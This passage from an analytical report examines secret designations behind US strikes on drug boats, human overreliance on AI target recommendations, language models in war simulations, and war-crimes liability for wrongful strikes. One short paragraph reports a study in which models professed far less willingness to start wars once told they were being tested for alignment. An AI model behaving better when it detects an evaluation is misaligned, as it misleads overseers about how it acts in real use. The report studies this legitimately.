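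Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), from a lawsuit over the government's secret legal reasoning, sets out the order of events. On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised the Pentagon to use force against "foreign criminal groups" designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the order to carry this out. The first strike took place on 2 September. Three days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose advice agencies traditionally follow, issued a classified opinion on the government's authority to conduct the strikes.

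The dates suggest that lawyers justified the strikes after the fact, but the *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026), by a senior OLC lawyer, gives a different explanation. It states that the office had advised lawyers from the White House and other agencies at a meeting several weeks earlier, before the President authorised force, and that the opinion put that advice in writing.

The opinion has a list attached to it. The Intercept's *Trump Has a Secret List of 24 “Designated Terrorist Organizations”* cites three government sources who said the list has 24 entries. Two of the sources named some of the groups: the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, the Colombian guerrilla movement Ejército de Liberación Nacional (ELN), Cártel de los Soles, which the US describes as a criminal group led by Venezuelan officials, and several groups affiliated with Mexico's Sinaloa Cartel. All this depends on anonymous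 officials, although CNN had also reported the number 24.

Daran, the phone repairer in the earlier example, at least knew that the Front was at war and that it was dangerous to be around its fighters. A deckhand on the Venezuelan coast cannot look up whether the man who hires him works for one of the 24 groups.

### How public designation works

The United States also has a public list of foreign terrorist organisations. Under section 219 of the Immigration and Nationality Act, the Secretary of State may add a group only if it is foreign, it engages in terrorism or keeps the ability and intent to do so, and this threatens American nationals or national security. The Secretary must notify congressional leaders a week in advance and then publish the name. The group then has 30 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the designation. The judges can read classified evidence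 that the group never sees, and they can overturn a designation that lacks substantial support.

| | Public list | Secret list |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Published in the Federal Register | 24, most of them unknown |
| Criteria | Set by statute | Not published |
| Congress | Leaders notified before each designation | Some members saw the list after the strikes began |
| Court review | The group can sue within 30 days | No known procedure |
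| Main consequences | Frozen funds, prosecution of supporters, immigration bans | Military attack, on the administration's view |

The public process can correct mistakes, although it favours the government and judges will not review the finding that a group threatens national security. The People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group that the State Department listed in 1997, challenged its listing in court several times. In 2010 judges held that the department should have shown the group the unclassified evidence before deciding, and in 2012 the department removed it from the list.

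Some groups on the secret list are also on the State Department's public list of terrorist organizations. The department listed the ELN in 1997 and both Tren de Aragua and the Sinaloa Cartel in February 2025. That weakens the case for secrecy, at least for these groups, since they already know that the U.S. government regards them as terrorists. Public listing doesn't settle whether their members are lawful targets, because the statute contains no test for whether the United States is at war with a group. Whoever compiled the secret list had to answer that question, and nobody has published the test they used.

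The listing of Cártel de los Soles may have been a mistake. According to The Intercept, some experts doubt that the cartel exists as an organisation and think the name describes a system of corruption. If they are right, nobody can belong to it, yet someone accused of membership would still find the accusation hard to disprove. Publication alone would not have prevented such a mistake, since the State Department put the same name on its public list in November 2025, but the public listing did allow outsiders to object.

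### From a listed group to a boat

Even with a list of groups, officials have to determine which boats are connected to them. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee who attended a Pentagon briefing in the autumn of 2025, said officials told members that if they could not show a connection between a boat and a listed group, they left the boat for law enforcement to stop and search. When members asked what counted as a connection and how officials established one, she said, "we didn't get a lot of good information on that."

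Hegseth's August order reportedly allowed the military to strike boats without positively identifying anyone aboard, and military briefers told lawmakers that they did not know everyone's identity before an attack. In this respect, the strikes resemble signature strikes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was not confident that the safeguards of earlier counterterrorism campaigns were in place.

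The evidence about drugs appears to be stronger. Six government officials told The Intercept they were highly confident that most or all of the boats had been smuggling drugs, and sources said the intelligence came from informants and intercepted communications. The Associated Press looked into the lives of nine of the dead and found that all had been smuggling drugs. They included labourers, a fisherman and a motorcycle taxi driver, and most were on their first or second trip. One was a local crime boss, but none was a "narco-terrorist" or a gang leader.

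All nine nominations would be correct if the criterion were whether the men were carrying drugs, but quite possibly none would be if it were whether they belonged to an armed group at war with the United States. Nine men from one poor region are not a random sample, but the difference between the two counts is too large to depend much on how the reporters chose them.

A hypothetical example shows how accuracy depends on the criterion used. Suppose intelligence is right about the drugs on 95 of every 100 boats, 80% of those 95 boats are carrying drugs for a listed group, and one in five crew members on the listed groups' boats is a member. An official could truthfully describe the intelligence as 95% accurate, even though 76 of the 100 boats are carrying drugs for a listed group and only about 15% of the people killed are members of one.

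A Coast Guard crew that boards a boat learns whether it was right about the cargo. A missile usually destroys that evidence, and Jacobs had the impression that the military was hardly collecting any afterwards. Survivors could provide evidence, as prisoners did after the ground raids of Operation Haymaker, but briefers admitted to members of Congress that they lacked the evidence to hold or prosecute the survivors. The government therefore killed people on evidence it could not have used to jail them. This does not prove that the survivors were innocent, since a criminal court demands more proof than an intelligence agency and the government may not want to reveal its sources.

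Two families dispute even the claim that drugs were involved. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo were Trinidadians who had been fishing off Venezuela and working on farms there. It says they were on their way home on 14 October 2025 when a strike killed all six people on their boat. No court has tested this account. The United States announces these strikes, which gives the families an advantage over Bilal Abdul Kareem, the journalist who could not show who had attacked him in Syria. But the government may still invoke the state secrets privilege when the families ask for the intelligence behind the strike.

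### A war or a police matter

The administration says that the United States is in a *non-international armed conflict* with the groups on the list, meaning a war between a state and an organised armed group. In such a war, forces may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Outside armed conflict, officials may kill a suspect only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Drug smuggling alone does not meet that standard, so the legality of every strike depends on the designation.

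Critics say there is no war. To decide whether one exists, international courts look for a group organised enough to fight and for violence that is more than sporadic. The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* reports that Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, had seen no evidence of an armed attack on the United States or of smugglers taking part in military-like hostilities. Selling someone a dangerous product is not normally an armed attack, even though drugs kill many Americans, as the President often points out. The ELN is an armed group by any definition, but its war has been with the Colombian state. The critics' objection is hard to answer for the publicly named groups, and nobody outside the government can assess it for the rest.

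A second objection is that, even if there is a war, a man who steers a boat for a cartel is a civilian unless he also fights for it. President Trump and Hegseth have usually described the dead as members of terrorist organisations, which would make the people the targets. But two sources told The Intercept that the lawyers who wrote the opinion treated the drugs as the military objective, because selling them raises money for the cartels' side of the war. The crew's deaths would then be collateral damage, to be weighed against the military advantage of destroying the cargo.

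This theory would explain why the August order did not require anyone to identify the crew. The theory depends on a disputed reading of the law, under which an enemy's sources of revenue are military objectives. The United States has long accepted a version of that reading, but many other states and scholars hold that an object must contribute more directly to military action.

Under this theory, the government also concedes more than it does in its public statements. If the crew are civilians, the military has to take feasible precautions to spare them. When American aircraft attacked oil trucks that earned money for ISIS in November 2015, they first dropped leaflets telling the drivers to run. Crews at sea have nowhere to run, but American forces had stopped boats like these for decades and arrested the people on them. The government would have to explain why that was no longer feasible.

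### Was software involved?

Court filings and officials' published accounts do not show that machine learning helped select the boats, but it may have. The intercepts came partly from the NSA, which built SKYNET, and the military rarely discloses which strikes Project Maven contributed to. The campaign, Operation Southern Spear, takes its name from a Navy project that used robot boats and drones against smuggling, but patrolling with drones does not require software that selects which boat to hit.

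If analysts chose every boat by hand, the case shows that secrecy can cause much of the problem without automation. Outsiders would still not know the names of the groups or what connects a boat to one, and hardly anyone would be checking the result. In Gaza, by contrast, everyone knew that Israel was fighting Hamas, but Israel kept secret how it defined a member and what threshold the software used.

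Automation could increase the number of strikes in a campaign that has averaged about five a month. Software trained on these strikes would, like SKYNET, rely on doubtful examples, because the military has apparently collected little evidence of who or what was aboard the boats.

### The demand for the list and the opinion

In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi refused to confirm to senators that the opinion existed, but a nominee for the Army's top legal post acknowledged it in another hearing the same day, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive*. In mid-November the administration put 20 copies in a secure room for members of Congress and their staff. One senator said afterwards that the reasoning was broad enough "to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly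 Boat Strikes*.

A member of Congress who reads the list in a secure room can't ask an outside expert on Venezuelan gangs whether an entry makes sense. Himes had complained earlier that month that only a handful of members had seen it, and asked that all of Congress receive the opinion and the list. Neither the opinion nor the list has been published since.

Members of Congress can vote without publishing anything, but their votes have so far failed to stop the campaign. In November 2025 the Senate rejected, by 51 to 49, a resolution against unauthorised hostilities in or against Venezuela. The opinion reportedly concludes that the War Powers Resolution, which limits unauthorised "hostilities" to 60 days, does not cover the boat strikes. The government therefore claims to be at war to justify killing people, while denying that the strikes are hostilities that would require it to ask Congress.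 Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could still end the strikes through the annual defence bill.

In June, the Pentagon defended its refusal to give the New York Times footage of several strikes (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Say NYT Boat Strike Video Request Risks Security Harm*). Footage might show packages on deck or people waving for help, but not which group, if any, the crew worked for.

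In December 2025, the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights filed a freedom-of-information suit, which is the main attempt to get the opinion. The government withheld the whole document because it was classified and because it was confidential legal advice. Watzel argued that officials would stop asking for candid written advice if they expected it to become public. He also distinguished advice given before a decision from a public explanation of the decision. These are fair reasons to withhold the opinion, but they do not explain why the government could not publish the list and the criteria separately.

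On 30 September 2026, Judge Engelmayer rejected two of the three privileges the government had claimed. According to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), he found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes. Under the *working law* doctrine, an agency cannot apply secret law and withhold it by calling it advice.

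The third privilege, for communications with the President and his advisers, might still cover the entire opinion. Engelmayer held that the government could lose this privilege by sharing the opinion outside that group for other purposes, such as instructing the military. He ordered the government to give him, privately if it wished, the name of everyone who had seen the opinion, with the date and the reason. The Pentagon's general counsel had said only that "limited senior" officials and their lawyers had read its copy.

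This gives the government an awkward incentive to limit who reads the opinion. Its legal case for secrecy is strongest if most of the officers who carry out the strikes have never seen the reasoning behind them. The officers may have other instructions based on that reasoning, but those are also secret.

The government asked Engelmayer to withdraw his order, arguing that circulation inside the executive branch could never end the privilege and that a judge should not ask who had read the document. He already had the opinion itself when he called each argument "baseless" on 27 October. The government filed a further declaration and brief on 10 November. The ACLU replied on 20 November, urging the judge to find that the privilege does not apply, as Kalmbacher (2026) describes in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*. Engelmayer had not ruled when that article appeared the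 next day.

A ruling for the ACLU would probably make the legal reasoning public before the names. Kalmbacher's earlier report, *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (2026), explains that the two sides had moved closer on the exemptions for classified material, which could allow a redacted release. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) maintains that parts of the opinion contain classified facts and intelligence sources. If the list is among those parts, the public could learn why the government thinks it may legally attack the 24 groups without learning which groups they are.

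## Experiments on machine recommendations and the people who check them

Armed forces usually answer worries about wrong nominations by pointing out that a person checks each one. After a real strike, there is rarely ground truth for judging that check. In an experiment, researchers set the right answers, so they can count how often a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right. It can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew overrode it.

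### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 45% completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The public group came from a 2022 survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

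Both groups looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or an enemy's, using three features that the researchers had explained: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had ten or seven seconds for each picture. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the respondent could keep or change the answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and supposedly either had finished extensive testing or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

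In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice. The main results therefore cover only the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
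| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The estimates in the third row are adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the totals suggest that the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, who then had nothing to change. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so 44% of all rounds means that cadets kept their answer nearly nine times out of ten when the AI was right, but most of them had probably already identified the aircraft correctly. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine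 from confidence in one's own answer.

The same way of counting makes the reviewers in the third row look slightly less biased than they were. A cadet who started with the wrong answer and heard a mistaken AI agree had no reason to switch, so he does not count as biased, even though his answer stayed wrong. If both groups began with the right answer as often as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer for a wrong one about 11% of the time, and the public did so about 35% of the time.

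The researchers credit the cadets' education, which teaches all of them about military technology and its responsible use. The cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI (0.41 against 0.25) and were more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, whereas the public reacted almost equally to both.

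Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot prove this explanation, and one of their results counts against part of it. In their statistical model, cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice, but people who knew more about AI were not. Discipline, motivation or the academy's selection of students might explain the gap between the groups just as well. The groups also answered three years apart, and chatbots became common in between, though the researchers doubt that this matters for recognising aircraft.

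### Two earlier experiments and a later one

The public group came from a larger experiment in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which 9,000 adults did the same aircraft task. People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about how well they understand AI. But these rates include sensible changes as well as mistaken ones, and the result for people with the most background is uncertain because few respondents knew much about AI. Only 25 got both knowledge questions fully right.

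Respondents also changed their answers more often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. That is reasonable if the testing was good, but it means that announcing that "the system is 90% accurate" may weaken the human check, even if the figure came from a poor sample.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people much less information to check the machine's advice against. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned everyone that it could be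 wrong, and it disagreed at random half of the time.

The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. When the robot's answer differed from theirs, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill 62% and 67% of the time. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment, and from 65% to 41% in the second, below the 50% expected from guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answers nearly as often when it only displayed text in a box as when it was a talking humanoid.

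Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so those who trusted the machine's visual recognition more than their own fading memory had good reason to switch. Holbrook and colleagues stress that they did not try to reproduce real military targeting.

In the aircraft task, unlike in the other task, a doubtful respondent could compare the picture with a guide to the three features. This guide may explain more of the difference between the two experiments than military training does, although the tasks differ too much to be sure. Reviewers of real nominations may or may not have something similar to check against. An analyst could have seen a playground in a satellite image of the school in Minab, but an analyst who receives a high score for Daran, the phone repairer in the earlier example, has nothing comparable to look at.

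Later work with military participants has studied moral judgements instead of factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. The cadets then had to choose among five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets (48%) moved towards it, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

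No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the change in answers may have come from being asked again. The result still matters for judgements of proportionality, which have no equivalent of a guide to wings and tails.

### What language models recommend

In these experiments, the researchers decided when the machine would be wrong. Other researchers have studied what language models recommend when their answers aren't set in advance. That research matters more now that Claude has reportedly suggested targets through the Maven Smart System.

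In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on *dual-use* targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a power station or a bridge. The last column below shows what random choice would produce if every country used all its actions.

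| Per simulation | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 42 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 | 42 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% | Nearly all |

All three models sometimes attacked civilians, which is never lawful, but less than a tenth as often as random choice would have. They were much more likely to attack dual-use targets, which are sometimes lawful. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll based on past attacks, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have missed some of the danger.

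Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison. The menu also labelled every target correctly, so the experiment tested whether a model would attack something it had been told was a hospital. A model that never did so could still have picked the Minab school from a menu that repeated the school's false label.

Newer models do fairly well on a different test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and measured how often their plans obeyed the legal limits that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop, as might be necessary in the field, complied only 31% to 38.5% of the time. Most violations involved rules that the models had failed to identify.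 These scores cannot show improvement since Drinkall's study because the measures are so different. Three of the nine models also marked the plans, using checklists from military lawyers.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) covers more models, 21 of them, with 519 questions based on American military rules, and also found large differences between them.

A model's good score on a test may not predict how it behaves in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. The question was about starting wars rather than choosing targets, but a model that recognises a legal test might likewise choose targets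 more carefully than it would in use.

### What the reviewers knew

The human experiments lacked several conditions of real targeting. Some put people under time pressure, but only for a few minutes, and Holbrook and colleagues set no time limit. The cadets at West Point judged ten aircraft, and nobody has measured how they would do after hundreds of files on a night shift.

Participants in the West Point survey had no superior who wanted a particular answer. In Gaza, one officer said, superiors shouted for more targets, and before the Minab strike senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures require staff to trust a system more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation, and researchers won't detect it by experimenting on individuals.

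The cadets also received course credit whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. With lives at stake, they might check more carefully, or they might be more afraid of being blamed for a missed attack if they overruled the machine.

The AI adviser's error rate was unrealistic too. The adviser was right about half the time, whereas officers reportedly believed that Lavender was right nine times out of ten. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets may therefore have caught a larger share of the AI's errors than people would catch with a system that is usually right.

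Most importantly for secret designations, all the participants knew the criteria. Horowitz and Kahn explained which wings and tails belonged to the enemy, and Holbrook's participants knew which symbol meant civilians. No published experiment appears to have tested reviewers who did not know what made someone a target. The nearest evidence comes from Horowitz and Kahn's harder aircraft rounds, in which respondents knew the three features but could not see one of them, and changed their answers somewhat more often. Reviewers who don't know the criteria might rely on the machine even more, or they might refuse to approve anything.

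A small change to the aircraft task could fill this gap. Researchers could show half the reviewers the picture and the AI's verdict without the guide. A second version could give reviewers the official guide while the software relied on a different pattern it had found in the data. This second version would be closer to the position of an analyst with a security clearance reviewing Daran's file.

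### Ten times as many nominations

Even a good reviewer approves more wrong targets when the number of nominations rises. The number of wrong targets approved equals the number of nominations, times the share that are wrong, times the share of those errors that reviewers miss. In the invented figures below, 20% of nominations are wrong and reviewers never reject a correct one.

| | Before | Ten times as many, same care | Ten times as many, same staff |
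|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations a month | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong targets approved | 2 | 20 | 120 |
| Right targets approved | 80 | 800 | 800 |
| Precision after review | 98% | 98% | 87% |

The 90% catch rate is roughly what the cadets achieved with a guide in front of them. Reviewers would have to catch 99% of errors to keep the number of wrong targets at two a month. Better software would help, but even if it halved the share of wrong nominations, reviewers who caught 90% of them would still let ten through each month.

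In the middle column, reviewing each file as carefully as before takes ten times as many reviewers, which would cancel much of the labour saving that makes the software attractive. With the same staff, a reviewer who used to spend two hours on a file has 12 minutes. That is far longer than the 20 seconds reported in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. The 40% in the last column is a guess at the effect, close to the share of Holbrook's laboratory participants who stuck to their answer when the robot disagreed.

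Two reviewers who each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%, but only if they make their mistakes independently. That is unlikely if both read the same mistaken file.

A commander could fairly reply that the force in the middle column also hits ten times as many lawful targets, at the same error rate. Whether it needs to hit that many is a military question that can't be settled by measuring precision. But precision after review is 98% in both of the first two columns, so a commander who received only that figure would not learn that wrong targets had risen from two a month to 20.

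## Who is legally responsible for a wrongly nominated target

Suppose the reviewers miss the error in the file of Daran, the phone repairer in the earlier example, and the air force kills him. At least five people contributed: the official who wrote the criteria for membership of the Front, the engineer who trained the software, the analyst who compiled the file, the commander who approved the strike, and the general who ordered the force to use the system. Whether any of them committed a war crime depends largely on what that person knew or suspected. The state may have broken the law even if none of the five committed a war crime.

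### The mental element

Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to "wilfully" make civilians the object of an attack that kills or seriously injures them. The Protocol covers wars between states, but a similar crime exists for wars against armed groups. An officer who knows that Daran is a civilian and has him killed is guilty on any reading of "wilfully". More often, the officer believes he is a fighter. If she suspects that she is wrong and goes ahead anyway, she is *reckless* (civil lawyers call a similar state of mind *dolus eventualis*). If the possibility never occurs to her but would have occurred to a careful officer, she is *negligent*.

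| What the approving officer had in mind | Rome Statute | Yugoslavia tribunal | US military reading of "willfully" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew Daran was a civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew of a substantial risk that he was, and accepted it | Not guilty | Guilty, at least in some cases | Not guilty |
| Did not see the risk, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" for a conviction. According to *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), an honest belief that the target was military clears the accused, however unreasonable the belief was. (Khan is the reporter who obtained the American casualty files.) The treaty's drafters considered including recklessness but left it out. In 2007, at an early stage of the case against the Congolese militia leader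 Thomas Lubanga, ICC judges interpreted the treaty to include recklessness, but the court's Appeals Chamber rejected that interpretation in 2014.

The tribunal that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars took a broader view. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, and held that a person "who recklessly attacks civilians acts 'wilfully'". The judges relied on a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which describes a reckless person as someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Later judgments repeated this test for attacks on civilians, though the tribunal refused to accept recklessness for one form of murder. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, concludes that the tribunals accepted recklessness only in specific, limited conditions. Galić's case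 also differs from Daran's because his troops fired into a besieged city, while the air force was looking for a fighter.

Hathaway and Khan argue that the Rome Statute's stricter test reflects the ICC's role as a court of last resort for the gravest crimes. Some scholars treat the test as the general rule, but Hathaway and Khan's view seems better, since the Statute itself provides that it does not limit other international law. The question matters because national courts would have to try most such cases.

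The law professor Jens Ohlin raised a different objection in Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), after an American gunship had killed 42 people at a hospital in Afghanistan. He argued that if recklessness counted as intent, every commander who foresaw that a lawful strike would kill bystanders would be guilty of attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that such collateral deaths are a separate issue. One can defend their reply on the ground that the relevant recklessness is about what the target is. An officer who bombs a building without caring whether it is a weapons depot or a hospital is reckless in this way. A commander who bombs what she knows to be a depot is not, and the rule of proportionality governs the deaths of bystanders. Ohlin proposed that states create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

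The US military reads "willfully" as "deliberately", according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026). After the hospital strike, the Pentagon punished 16 people administratively and explained that the label "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. American military law also has no list of war crimes, so prosecutors have to charge ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter. Even Cox, who is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, has said that applying those offences to targeting is like forcing a square peg through a round hole.

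An analysis quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) recommends a charge under Article 92 of the military code, a much less serious offence than murder. Prosecutors would only have to prove that the accused had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. This is probably the most realistic charge against anyone in Daran's case, because it covers carelessness, but the armed forces decide whether to bring it.

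### Was anyone reckless at Minab?

Lawyers have applied these standards to the American strike on the school in Minab, which a military database still listed as part of a naval base. Nobody has published evidence that the planners knew it was a school, so they would probably be innocent under the Rome Statute. The ICC has no jurisdiction anyway, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

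Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubted that the attack broke the rule of distinction, assuming that the attackers believed in good faith that the building was military. He thought the attack almost certainly broke the duty to take precautions. But the drafters of the Rome Statute left that breach off their list of war crimes because they considered the standard too vague for criminal punishment.

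Marta Bo, a researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), accepts that failing to verify a target is not itself a war crime. She argues that a gross failure can be evidence of one, and that the failure at Minab was so plain that those responsible could hardly deny having at least consciously accepted the risk. On the public evidence, that conclusion goes too far. Recklessness requires that the accused noticed the risk, and an obvious mistake proves only that a careful person would have noticed it. A planner who never opened the satellite image could have made a gross error without suspecting anything.

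Evidence of what people knew is more useful to a prosecutor. CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old data. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) describes a documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) analyst says that staff routinely told their superiors that target records had gone years without review. The agency's rules required a review every three to five years. The analyst also says that the agency had completed the files on very few of its hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that the leadership found this acceptable. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that knowingly relying on outdated information is closer to recklessness than to an accident.

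A defence lawyer would answer that the commanders knew the database was unreliable in general but had no reason to doubt this particular building. If 1% of its labels were wrong, an officer who approved one building ran a 1% risk of hitting a civilian site. An officer who approved a list of 1,000 buildings could expect about ten civilian sites on it, with only about a one in 23,000 chance that there were none. The same reasoning applies to Lavender, the Israeli program whose lists officers reportedly believed to be 90% accurate. An officer who approved one strike took a 10% risk of attacking a civilian, while whoever adopted a list of 37,000 people could be practically certain that thousands of them were civilians.

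This argument shifts the blame towards senior officers, but it may make too many of them liable. Every general in a long war knows that some targets will turn out to be wrong, and the law can't treat that knowledge alone as a crime. A court would have to decide whether the risk was justified, which depends on how hard it would have been to reduce. At Minab, checking a recent satellite picture would probably have been enough. A prosecution would still be new, because courts have judged attacks one at a time, and Hathaway and Khan found that the law has no mechanism for dealing with systemic errors.

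Rona suggests another basis for prosecution under the US War Crimes Act. The act incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare, as far as possible, buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. The rule does not list schools, but he thinks they fit the description. If he is right, failing to take precautions can be a crime under American law, and a later administration could prosecute it, since no time limit applies when the victims died. His reading is ambitious and would not help Daran's family, because the rule protects buildings only in wars between states.

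### The official, the engineer and the analyst

The official who wrote the criteria has never heard of Daran, but he knows what kinds of people they cover. If he included shopkeepers who serve fighters, he made a mistake of law, not of fact. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake about whether conduct is a crime is generally no defence, so when the criteria are broader than the law, he may be the easiest person to convict in theory. He would reply that states disagree about who takes a direct part in hostilities and that government lawyers approved his text. An outside prosecutor can't show how broad the criteria were while they stay secret.

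The engineer's legal position depends on what she found when she tested the model. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) would treat developers and procurement officers as accessories if they knowingly supplied a system that made unlawful attacks more likely. Scharf and Bazzy base this on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. However, Katanga knew that the attackers meant to commit crimes, and the provision the judges applied requires a group with a criminal purpose. An engineer who helps an air force look for fighters has not joined such a group, even if her software often fails to identify them correctly.

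Scharf and Bazzy also argue that their approach would remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant about their systems, but it might strengthen that incentive. If guilt depends on a knowing contribution, an engineer who never tests whether the model flags phone repairers is legally safer than one who tests it and reports the result. Other scholars have proposed *strict liability* (guilt without proof of fault), which would remove the incentive. Scharf and Bazzy reject it because international criminal law punishes people only if they are blameworthy, and most lawyers would probably agree.

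The analyst read Daran's score and believed it. Scharf and Bazzy ask whether relying on the score is a reasonable mistake, given the system's known limits, but before the ICC an honest mistake would be enough to excuse him. If he spent 20 seconds on each file because his superiors told him to, he was following orders, and Rona points out that a subordinate who does so is guilty only if he knew the orders were unlawful or they were manifestly so. The analyst's legal position would be much worse if he had noticed the sign over Daran's door and passed the file on anyway.

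### Commanders and their superiors

The commander who approved the strike is the most obvious person to hold responsible, since she made the final decision. In an analysis of the hospital strike that Hathaway and Khan discuss, Alex Whiting described the typical reckless commander as one who had time to reflect but was indifferent to whether targets were military or civilian. A commander who asked questions and received false answers does not fit that description.

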